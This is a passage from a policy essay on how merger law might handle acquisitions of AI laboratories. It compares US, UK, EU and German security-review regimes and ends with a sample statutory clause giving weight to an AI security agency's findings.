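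The power to call in deals covers both companies and assets, including know-how and intellectual property. The first acquisition the government blocked, in July 2022, was the University of Manchester's agreement to license its vision-sensor technology to a Chinese company. An acqui-hire that includes a copy of a start-up's model could fall under the same power, though the hiring alone would not.

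Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) records 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were mandatory. That is nearly four times the 347 notices and declarations CFIUS handled in 2025, in a much smaller economy. This is surely partly because so much of the British regime is compulsory and because it applies to domestic buyers. According to Bristows, officials called in 54 of the 1,220 notified deals they reviewed, and six more that nobody had notified. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) reports that 44 in-depth reviews ended without further action. The government made nine final orders, down from 17 the year before, and blocked one acquisition, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

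Many harmless deals therefore have to wait so the government can find a few worrying ones. Ministers seem to think the rules cover too many deals. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) describes proposals that would narrow the duty to notify in AI, though they would widen it for data centres. Defence, rather than AI, accounts for most notifications (58 percent). A low rate of intervention may mean that most sales are safe, or that buyers with something to hide stay away.

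The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's counterpart to the FTC, reviews competition separately. Usually the two reviews run side by side and the buyer needs to pass both. If they conflict, section 31 of the Act lets the minister, after consulting the CMA, direct it to do or not to do something in a merger case when this is necessary and proportionate to protect national security. For instance, if the CMA wanted a buyer to sell a laboratory's model to a rival with poor security, the minister could tell it to find another remedy. Ministers don't seem to have used this power publicly yet. Even so, it is clear in advance that the minister can overrule the CMA, whereas a duty to give a security agency's recommendation substantial weight leaves open whose view prevails.

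Britain used to review mergers for competition and national security in one procedure. When Nvidia tried to buy the British chip designer Arm, a minister intervened on national security grounds in April 2021. The CMA then had to report on competition and pass on what others had told it about security. In November the government ordered a longer inquiry into both. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, after the FTC had also sued to block it, so nobody had to decide whether the security objection would have been enough by itself.

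### Europe splits the power in two

In the European Union, the European Commission reviews the largest cross-border mergers, and member states may not apply their own competition law to them. However, Article 21(4) of the Merger Regulation lets a member state take "appropriate measures" to protect public security, the plurality of the media or the soundness of financial institutions. For any other public interest, it has to ask the Commission first, and the Commission answers within 25 working days.

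A government that relies on Article 21(4) can block a merger that the Commission has cleared, or add conditions to it, but it can't allow one that the Commission has prohibited. Its measures must also be proportionate and compatible with the rest of EU law, and the Commission checks whether they are. In 2021 Hungary used its foreign investment rules to veto the sale of the insurer Aegon's Hungarian business to Vienna Insurance Group, an Austrian company. The Commission, which had cleared the merger, ruled in February 2022 that Hungary had broken Article 21. It doubted that an established insurer from another member state threatened any fundamental interest of Hungarian society. Member states can therefore make their own security judgments, but the Commission can review them, whereas the American President's findings are not subject to a similar review.

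Germany has a power that works in the opposite direction. If the Federal Cartel Office prohibits a merger under German law, the companies can ask the economics minister to authorise it. The minister may do so if the benefits to the economy as a whole outweigh the harm to competition, or if an overriding public interest justifies the merger. The minister must first obtain an opinion from the Monopolies Commission, an independent panel of experts, and since 2017 has had to give separate reasons for any decision that departs from it. The panel's opinion therefore gets something close to "substantial weight", though in American law that term doesn't include a duty to reply.

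Companies have used the procedure only a little over twenty times since 1973, and ministers have granted about ten of the applications. In 2002 the ministry let the energy company E.ON buy Ruhrgas, Germany's main gas importer, partly to secure energy supplies, although the Monopolies Commission had advised against it. Competitors persuaded a court in Düsseldorf to suspend the authorisation, and the deal went ahead only after E.ON had settled with them. In 2016 the same court suspended an authorisation for the supermarket chain Edeka to buy its smaller rival Kaiser's Tengelmann. The judges saw grounds to suspect the minister, Sigmar Gabriel, of bias, partly because of undocumented talks with the companies. Gabriel rejected the criticism.

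This closely resembles Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper. In both cases, officials allegedly reached a private understanding with the companies and then defended it in the name of the national interest. But the German minister had to issue a reasoned decision, and the Cartel Office had already published its finding that the merger would harm competition, so everyone could see what the minister was overriding. DOJ has not published the security reasoning behind its settlement.

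Neither European power would cover every AI deal. The German minister cannot block a merger that the Cartel Office allows, and Germany's separate investment review, like CFIUS, applies to foreign buyers.

### Advice against a separate decision

The systems would treat the two hypothetical deals, the outsider's purchase and the merger of the two small laboratories, in different ways.

| System | Lawful under competition law but dangerous | Unlawful under competition law but safer |
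|---|---|---|
| Substantial-weight clause | FTC or DOJ can investigate and delay | FTC or DOJ can decline to sue; states and private parties still can |
| CFIUS | President can block, if the buyer is foreign | No effect on the antitrust case |
| UK Act | Minister can block or set conditions, whatever the buyer's nationality | Minister can direct the CMA if national security requires it |
| Article 21(4) | Member state can block or set conditions | Member state cannot override the Commission |
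| German ministerial authorisation | No power | Minister can authorise the merger |

A CFIUS-style review can block a deal but cannot save one that antitrust law would stop, because its approval leaves antitrust law unchanged. The weight clause has the opposite bias. A legislator who worries mainly about careless buyers should therefore prefer the review. If the legislator instead believes that fewer laboratories would be safer, the clause is more useful, and a power like the German minister's is more useful still.

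A separate review also has a clearer legal basis. An official who blocks a sale because of weak network security can give that as the reason instead of pretending that the case is about prices. Some competition authorities are instead moving towards weighing broader policy goals in merger review. Freshfields' *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026) notes that the European Commission's draft merger guidelines recognise "resilience" as a possible benefit of a merger, and that Chinese merger review may be bound up with the goal of technological self-sufficiency. It also finds that reviews of AI deals are becoming harder to predict. But "national security" can be vague too, and Britain's Act deliberately leaves the term undefined. An American law on AI could use a narrower test, such as whether a deal makes theft of a listed kind of model more likely.

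Neither advice to the FTC nor a separate review is clearly faster. Advice adds no procedure for the companies, but it has to arrive within the FTC's first 30 days. A separate review has its own timetable and can delay a deal after the FTC has finished with it. A 45-day security review would have fitted into the 59 days that SpaceX took to buy Cursor, but a further investigation would not have. In Britain, complex cases take about 110 working days from filing to resolution, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, which adds that officials increasingly ask for information, which stops the clock.

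Both reviews are secretive. CFIUS has to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, although the President's decisions are public. The British government does not have to publish anything about a particular deal unless it makes a final order. The public would not see a mistaken clearance in either country. A weight clause would be no better unless it required publication, though some of the advice could come out in court, where the FTC must present evidence to a judge.

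The American version of a separate review looks weakest on accountability. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. In June President Trump allowed the purchase, after Nippon Steel had accepted a security agreement that gave the government a special share with veto rights. Supporters can argue that the agreement removed the danger, and critics that the security concern was only ever political, but the law gives no judge the power to decide who is right.

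The same power over domestic AI companies would be more worrying, because a President could use it against a lab that had displeased him by blocking it from buying a supplier or selling itself. When the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a judge could review the decision and find it baseless. Under a law copied from the CFIUS statute, a judge could hear constitutional complaints but could not review whether the risk was real.

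British courts can demand a little more of the government. In 2022, the government ordered LetterOne, an investment company founded by Russian billionaires, to sell a regional broadband provider called Upp. LetterOne challenged the order, and the High Court rejected the challenge in 2024 after hearing the case, including secret evidence. The judge gave the government a lot of room on national security, as judges generally do, but ministers still had to defend their reasons to someone outside the government. A judge in an American merger case goes much further and decides the matter afresh, which is the best argument for leaving the decision with the antitrust system.

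### Controlling the model instead of the merger

A merger matters to an AI security agency mostly because of what happens to the model afterwards. If the agency could decide who may hold the weights or run the model, as under the permits in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, it might not need any say over the sale. A property company could buy an AI laboratory, but it could not hold the weights until its network was secure enough. Permits would work equally well for purchases, acqui-hires, licensing deals and companies with poor security that had made no acquisition.

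Under the CFIUS statute, the President may act only if other laws are inadequate, and the committee closes a case when other laws deal adequately with the concern. If Congress licensed dangerous models, applying the same rule to merger control would limit it to risks the licences missed.

A licence alone would leave gaps. It would apply only to models above some threshold, so it would not cover a sale that joins a small but unusual model to a buyer's vast computing power, at least until the combined company trained a new model. It would not stop researchers from leaving or a buyer from closing the safety team unless its conditions covered those things. It is also better to learn before a sale closes that the agency will refuse a licence, because a later refusal would leave the laboratory with an owner who could not lawfully operate it while its staff left and its debts fell due.

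American law has a well-tried answer to this last problem in its rules for nuclear power. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may transfer a reactor licence, directly or indirectly through a change of control, without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission checks whether the new owner, American or foreign, has the technical skill and money to run the plant safely. The antitrust authorities can still challenge the merger on competition grounds, and they don't need the Commission's opinion on reactor safety to do so.

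An AI licence with the same condition would in effect be a security review of domestic buyers. It would be narrower than a domestic CFIUS because it would apply only to holders of licensed models. An ordinary regulator would make the decisions, subject to ordinary court review. The licence would also settle whether a permit remains valid after the company's shares are sold.

Emergency orders are a poor substitute for any of this, because a thief may already have the model's weights by the time the danger is imminent, and no order to the buyer will get them back.

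Congress has not created a licence for AI models to which the condition could be attached, and the FRONTIER Act would not create one either. In the meantime, security clearances offer a partial precedent. The defence agency in charge of them does not approve acquisitions, as Casey and colleagues point out, but it can end a contractor's clearance if the company doesn't deal with the risks of a new foreign owner. A laboratory that depends on secret government work would take that threat seriously. The government could write similar terms covering domestic buyers into its contracts without a new merger law, but a laboratory that sells only to the public could ignore them.

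## How strongly should a competition authority defer, and how could the rule be written?

A clause that tells the FTC and DOJ how much weight to give the AI security agency's recommendation is a smaller step than licensing AI models or reviewing domestic buyers for security risks. The right weight depends on what the agency knows better than the FTC and DOJ do, and on who controls the officials on both sides.

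### What the agency would know better

The FTC and DOJ employ economists who can estimate how a merger affects prices, but the two agencies are poorly equipped to test whether a model can write malware or whether a data centre could keep out foreign spies. An AI security agency would do such work every day. It might also hold classified intelligence about who is trying to steal a laboratory's model weights. A clause giving weight to the agency's recommendation would let that intelligence influence a review without dozens of FTC lawyers needing clearance to read it.

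Deference could also save time. An agency that had already tested a start-up's model and inspected its network could describe both within days, while FTC staff might need months to form their own view. This works only if the agency knew the start-up before the deal, and a new agency would know few start-ups. Companies would also benefit from a single government position, since DOJ might otherwise clear a purchase and the agency then refuse the permits. But a single position can still be wrong, and in the HPE and Juniper case DOJ's leaders reached one by overruling the staff who had investigated.

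The agency's advantage shrinks as it moves from measuring things to predicting them, so the weight should vary with the question.

| Question | Basis for the agency's answer | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| What can the target's model do? | Its own tests | Strong |
| How well do the two companies protect the weights now? | Its own inspections | Strong |
| Would the buyer keep the seller's safeguards? | A forecast from the buyer's plans and record | Moderate |
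| Would fewer laboratories slow a dangerous race? | A contested theory | Little |
| Would customers pay more? | No special knowledge | None |
| Does the deal break Section 7? | No special knowledge | None |

Even a skilled agency will often be wrong when dangerous deals are rare. Suppose that a clause covers 1,000 deals, of which 50 are truly dangerous. The agency warns about 90 percent of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, about 10 percent of the harmless ones. It then issues 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only 32 percent of its warnings are right. In general, the share of correct warnings is

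*qt* / (*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*),

where *q* is the share of deals that are dangerous, *t* is the chance that the agency warns about a dangerous deal, and *f* is the chance that it warns about a harmless one. If the agency cut *f* from 10 percent to 1 percent, 83 percent of its warnings would be right.

A one-in-three chance of danger can justify a closer look when the danger is a pandemic, but it doesn't justify treating the warning as conclusive. The agency's officials will also be tempted to warn too often, because people would blame them for a theft that followed a deal they had cleared, but would seldom notice when a warning stopped a harmless deal. Congress can improve the advice by limiting the rule to deals involving the most dangerous models, which raises *q*.

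### One President over both bodies

The case for deference depends on the agency's advice reflecting what its experts found. That is harder to believe if one person can dismiss the heads of both the agency and the competition authority.

DOJ has always answered to the President, but Congress gave the FTC some independence from him. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the President to remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

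Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, because it makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues in federal court, so the President must be able to dismiss its commissioners at will. He placed the freedom to decide whether to sue at the core of executive power, and a weight clause would mostly affect that decision. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the limits on removal. Congress has created more than two dozen agencies with similar protection, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution lets Congress limit the causes for removal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

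The President had claimed control of such agencies even before the firings. His order of February 18, 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), requires their chairmen to coordinate policies and priorities with the White House budget office, the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council. The order also lets the budget office stop an agency from spending money on specific activities or projects, as far as the law allows. It makes the President's and the Attorney General's opinions on questions of law binding on every executive branch employee, and nobody may argue otherwise for the government in court without permission.

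Suppose that FTC lawyers thought "substantial weight" meant careful consideration, while the security agency's lawyers thought it meant the FTC had to follow any advice it could not disprove. The Attorney General could choose one reading for both agencies. Because the Attorney General also heads DOJ, the leader of one competition authority would decide what the clause required of the other. The budget office could also try to cut off money for an investigation prompted by the security agency's warning.

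A critic can object that the clause would only disguise the President's wishes. If he favoured a deal, the agency would praise its safety and the FTC would defer. The best reply is that he doesn't need the clause for this, because he can already have the FTC drop the case. If the clause required published reasons, it would at least leave a record of what each official had claimed. This reply is weaker for deals the President dislikes, because the clause would give the FTC a respectable reason to hold up a purchase that does not harm competition.

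Congress might try to solve the problem by protecting the head of the security agency from dismissal. The ruling prevents this for an agency that issues permits, like the one in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, because it would clearly exercise executive power. The ruling might not cover a body that only tested models and reported the results. The Supreme Court left open the position of officials who hold no executive power, and said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist" them on the President. An adviser whose findings the FTC has to weigh would both serve Congress and shape an executive decision, so its protection would probably be challenged in court. The agency also couldn't rely on the possible exception for the Federal Reserve, because that exception rests on the history of the first national banks.

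### Conditions that have little to do with the deal

Merger review gives officials leverage, because delay costs the companies money. *The Regulatory Minefield*, by Aquila and Yuh of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes how the FCC has used this leverage to change companies' internal policies. In May 2025 it approved Verizon's $20 billion purchase of Frontier Communications one day after Verizon agreed to cut back its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. T-Mobile made similar promises in connection with two deals that July. In December AT&T promised to end its DEI initiatives when it bought wireless licences from UScellular, and the FCC relied on that promise in finding that the purchase served the public interest.

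The FCC approved Skydance's merger with Paramount, which owns CBS, in July 2025, after Paramount settled a lawsuit brought by President Trump and Skydance promised internal oversight to remove political bias from broadcasts. Aquila and Yuh think regulators could impose similar conditions on how companies oversee AI. They also warn that a concession in one deal can shape what regulators expect in the next.

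The FCC can do this because companies need its approval and it judges deals by the broad public interest. The FTC and DOJ have to prove harm to competition, which limits what they can demand, but they still have some discretion. In June 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic under a settlement that restricted agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. The FTC presented the restriction as a remedy for collusion between advertisers.

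An agency can win concessions even from a lawsuit it loses. According to *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the FTC lost its case against the investment firm GTCR's purchase of Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. But the suit had prompted the companies to sell part of a coatings business. If the FTC also had a security warning, it might press for more, including changes unrelated to the warning.

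The same testimony is some evidence of political influence. The FTC described itself as often "the tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities, and listed "DEI collusion" among the labour practices it is pursuing. But the priorities it mentioned were mostly ordinary, such as cheaper medicine and clear ticket prices, and it insisted it cannot choose which laws to enforce. None of this shows that the FTC has misused a merger review.

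Officials could use a security opinion to demand that an AI laboratory change what its models tell users about politics, or remove a safety rule the government finds inconvenient. The rule can reduce this danger by allowing only conditions that address a risk the agency has identified in writing. To end the delay, the companies might still make an informal promise, as HPE did when it offered to invest in the United States.

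### What officials say about AI deals

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, argued that antitrust authorities should be wary of intervening in AI. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He counted at least five leading laboratories that overtake one another almost every week. His remarks matter more than most commentary because the FTC's chairman has to coordinate policy with the council.

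Others want more scrutiny, including the senators who asked for investigations of AI and chip deals. FTC Chairman Ferguson agrees with Baasch about model developers but worries about chips and power. Baasch's argument depends on the number of rivals, so every merger between them weakens it. A merger of the two small laboratories in the invented example would leave four rivals. If the AI security agency endorsed that merger, an administration that already preferred to leave AI alone would have another reason not to sue. An administration that distrusted the largest developers could use the agency's warnings as reasons to sue them. Congress should therefore write the clause assuming that people it disagrees with will use it.

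### Secrecy, capture, delay and blame

Companies can't answer a warning they aren't allowed to read, and the public can't judge it. A court can examine classified evidence in private, as the British judge did in the LetterOne case, but many deals never reach a court. The usual remedy is an unclassified summary, with the secret evidence in an annex for the FTC or DOJ. This protects the companies reasonably well when the agency's advice is against them, but the public summary matters even more when the advice favours them, because nobody involved then has a reason to test it.

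Large companies would find it easier to persuade the agency, because they employ many of the people who understand its tests and can usually show better security than a start-up. An honest comparison would therefore often favour the larger buyer, and the agency could help concentrate the industry without any corruption. HPE's meetings with intelligence officials show how lobbying can make this worse. To counter both problems, the clause could require the agency to publish its contacts with the companies and to say whether an alternative to the purchase, such as renting protected servers, would bring the same security gain.

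Delay is easier to control, because the clause can set a short deadline and let the review continue if the security agency misses it. A deal could also close too soon, because the FTC has resumed ending the waiting period early for deals that raise no competition problem. A property company's purchase of an AI laboratory would appear to raise none, so the companies could close before the security agency had finished reading the file.

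The clause could also let officials escape blame. After a disaster, the FTC could say it had followed the experts, and the experts could say the FTC had made the decision. Roberts argues for presidential control because voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge, but few voters would choose a President based on how his officials handled the sale of one laboratory. It would help more if the security agency signed its findings of fact and the FTC or DOJ signed a separate decision, so that each was responsible only for its own part.

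### The 2022 Senate bill

Drafters could borrow parts of the clause from the U.S. Senate's *Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act of 2022*, a bill proposed by Senator Elizabeth Warren and eight colleagues that did not pass. It would have given other agencies a much stronger role. The FTC and DOJ could have rejected mergers without first going to court, and they would have had to reject any reported deal to which another agency objected on one of the grounds listed in the bill.

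The grounds for objecting differed by agency. The National Labor Relations Board could have objected that the deal would harm workers, and an office of the Small Business Administration that it would harm small businesses. Any federal agency with "substantial regulatory authority" over one of the companies could have objected that the deal would harm competition, or would materially harm the United States "as a customer, trading partner, or stakeholder". The word "stakeholder" seems broad enough to cover harm from stolen model weights. But CAISI, whose standards are voluntary, would probably not have had enough regulatory authority to object.

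The bill would have extended the first waiting period from 30 days to 120. The FTC or DOJ would have sent the other agencies all the companies' documents within the first 30 days, and an agency that objected would have had to justify its objection in writing before the waiting period ended. The waiting period could not have ended early unless every agency that received the documents consented. The FTC or DOJ would also have published its reasons for rejecting a deal, including the other agency's justification, and a summary of the factors it considered when it let one through.

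Only the merging companies could have challenged a rejection, and a judge could have overturned it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or contrary to the law. A rival or a state could not have sued over an agency's failure to object.

A permit-issuing AI security agency could have stopped the property company from buying the smallest laboratory. It could not have let the two small laboratories merge, because the bill banned any merger that raised the concentration index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. A clause requiring the competition authority to give weight to the agency's recommendation would tend to help the agency get a merger approved more than block one.

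An automatic veto is too strong for a security agency whose warnings may often be wrong. The FTC would have to act on even a poorly argued objection, and a judge would review the result only under a lenient reasonableness test. The bill's rules on sharing documents, deadlines and published reasons would work just as well if the FTC could reject the security agency's advice.

### Choosing the terms

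Whether the clause covers a deal should depend on the model involved, not the price. If the agency listed the models whose theft or misuse would create a major security risk, the duty could apply whenever a buyer gained control of one or received a copy of its weights. To cover acqui-hires, it should also apply when a buyer hires most of the people who built a listed model. Companies might then hire slightly fewer than half to avoid the duty, but a vaguer test would leave them unsure whether it applied. The list could describe models by their tested abilities to avoid naming secret ones.

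Congress should put the duty to notify in the statute itself. In 2022 it told the FTC to collect information about subsidies from foreign governments that threaten American interests. The FTC did so through its new merger form, so the requirement ended when the Texas court struck the form down. The clause should also expressly let the FTC and DOJ share merger documents with the agency, because the notification law restricts what they may disclose.

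If the agency had to give its advice within twenty days, the reviewers would have ten days left to decide whether to issue a second request. The agency could send further findings if a longer investigation followed, but the reviewers should not delay the investigation to wait for them.

The FTC should defer to the agency's findings of fact but not to its preferred outcome. If the agency reports that an intruder could copy the model's weights from an ordinary office computer, the FTC should accept this unless it has good evidence to the contrary. If the agency recommends blocking the deal, the FTC should consider its reasons but not defer to the recommendation, because the agency doesn't apply antitrust law. The energy regulator's duty to publish its reasons for rejecting wildlife agencies' advice is a good model for handling disagreements.

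Courts can enforce a duty to reply to the security agency's recommendation much more easily than a duty to give it weight. A judge can see whether the FTC published its reasons, but would struggle to decide whether it had taken a warning seriously enough, and probably couldn't order it to sue. Someone also has to be able to sue to enforce the duty. The security agency would be a poor choice, since the Attorney General could stop it from contradicting the government's position. State attorneys general would be a better choice because they are outside the President's control and already sue over mergers.

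The remaining choice is whether Congress should amend Section 7. If it did, judges would have to decide whether an acquisition makes AI more dangerous, and Congress would have to say whether greater safety can excuse a merger that harms competition.

### A sample clause

This version leaves Section 7 alone:

> (a) A deal is covered if it gives a buyer control of a listed model or a copy of its weights, or if the buyer hires most of the people who developed the model. (b) The companies shall notify the AI security agency and the competition authorities of a covered deal at least 30 days before closing it. The authorities may share the companies' documents with the agency, which shall keep them confidential. (c) Within 20 days, the agency may send the authorities written findings on the model's dangerous capabilities, on how well each company protects the weights, and on whether a less restrictive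 arrangement would protect them as well. The authorities may not end a waiting period before then. (d) The authorities shall give substantial weight to the agency's findings of fact, but not to its view of whether the deal is lawful. They may seek a security condition only to address a risk that the findings describe. (e) When a review ends, the reviewing authority shall publish a summary of the findings, its view of the market and its reasons for departing from any finding. It may withhold details that would help an attacker. A State attorney general may ask a court to order publication. (f) Nothing in this section changes what Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids.

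A legislator who wanted to change the law could replace (f):

> (f) Section 7 also forbids a covered deal if the government proves that the deal would make theft of a listed model substantially more likely, unless the buyer accepts conditions that prevent this. If a covered deal lessens competition, the companies may defend it by proving that its security benefits clearly outweigh the harm to competition and that no less harmful arrangement would achieve those benefits.

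### The two invented deals under the clause

The property company has to notify because it would control a listed model. Within 20 days the agency reports that the buyer's network is badly protected. The FTC accepts this, but under the first version of (f) it still has no violation to prove. It closes the review and publishes its reasons, and the sale goes ahead.

The clause still achieves a little. The buyer receives an expert list of its weaknesses, and its directors would have trouble explaining later why they had ignored it. However, if the FTC announces that a laboratory's weights are about to move to a weak network, it tells hackers where to look. Paragraph (e) lets the FTC withhold the details, but even the fact that the security agency had found a serious weakness could attract an attack. The public summary may have to wait until the buyer has repaired the network, when it would be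 least useful to everyone else.

Under the second version of (f), the FTC could sue, but it would have to prove to a judge that theft had become substantially more likely, and the buyer could contest the evidence. The case would probably end in a settlement that kept the weights on the laboratory's current servers and had the agency inspect them every year.

When the two small laboratories merge, the agency finds that the smaller one can't protect its weights and the larger one can. The FTC gives that finding substantial weight, but under the first version of the rule it may still sue, because the merger would be presumptively unlawful and better security would be no defence.

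Paragraph (e) requires the FTC to explain a decision not to sue. The FTC might have to admit that it expected the merger to harm competition but put security first, and a state attorney general could quote that admission in a lawsuit against the merger. To avoid this, the FTC might define the market widely enough to make the merger look harmless. The duty to publish its market definition would not prevent this, but it would at least let customers and economists point out that the market was too wide.

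Under the second version, the companies could offer security as a defence. They would have to show that the smaller laboratory could not simply pay the larger one, or anyone else, to guard its weights. This defence would probably fail if hackers were the only threat. It would be stronger if the danger came from the smaller laboratory's own staff, because securing a server does little to stop theft by people who are allowed to use it. The judge would then have to decide whether a lower risk of theft is worth the loss of one of five competitors, a kind of comparison that Justice Brennan refused to make.
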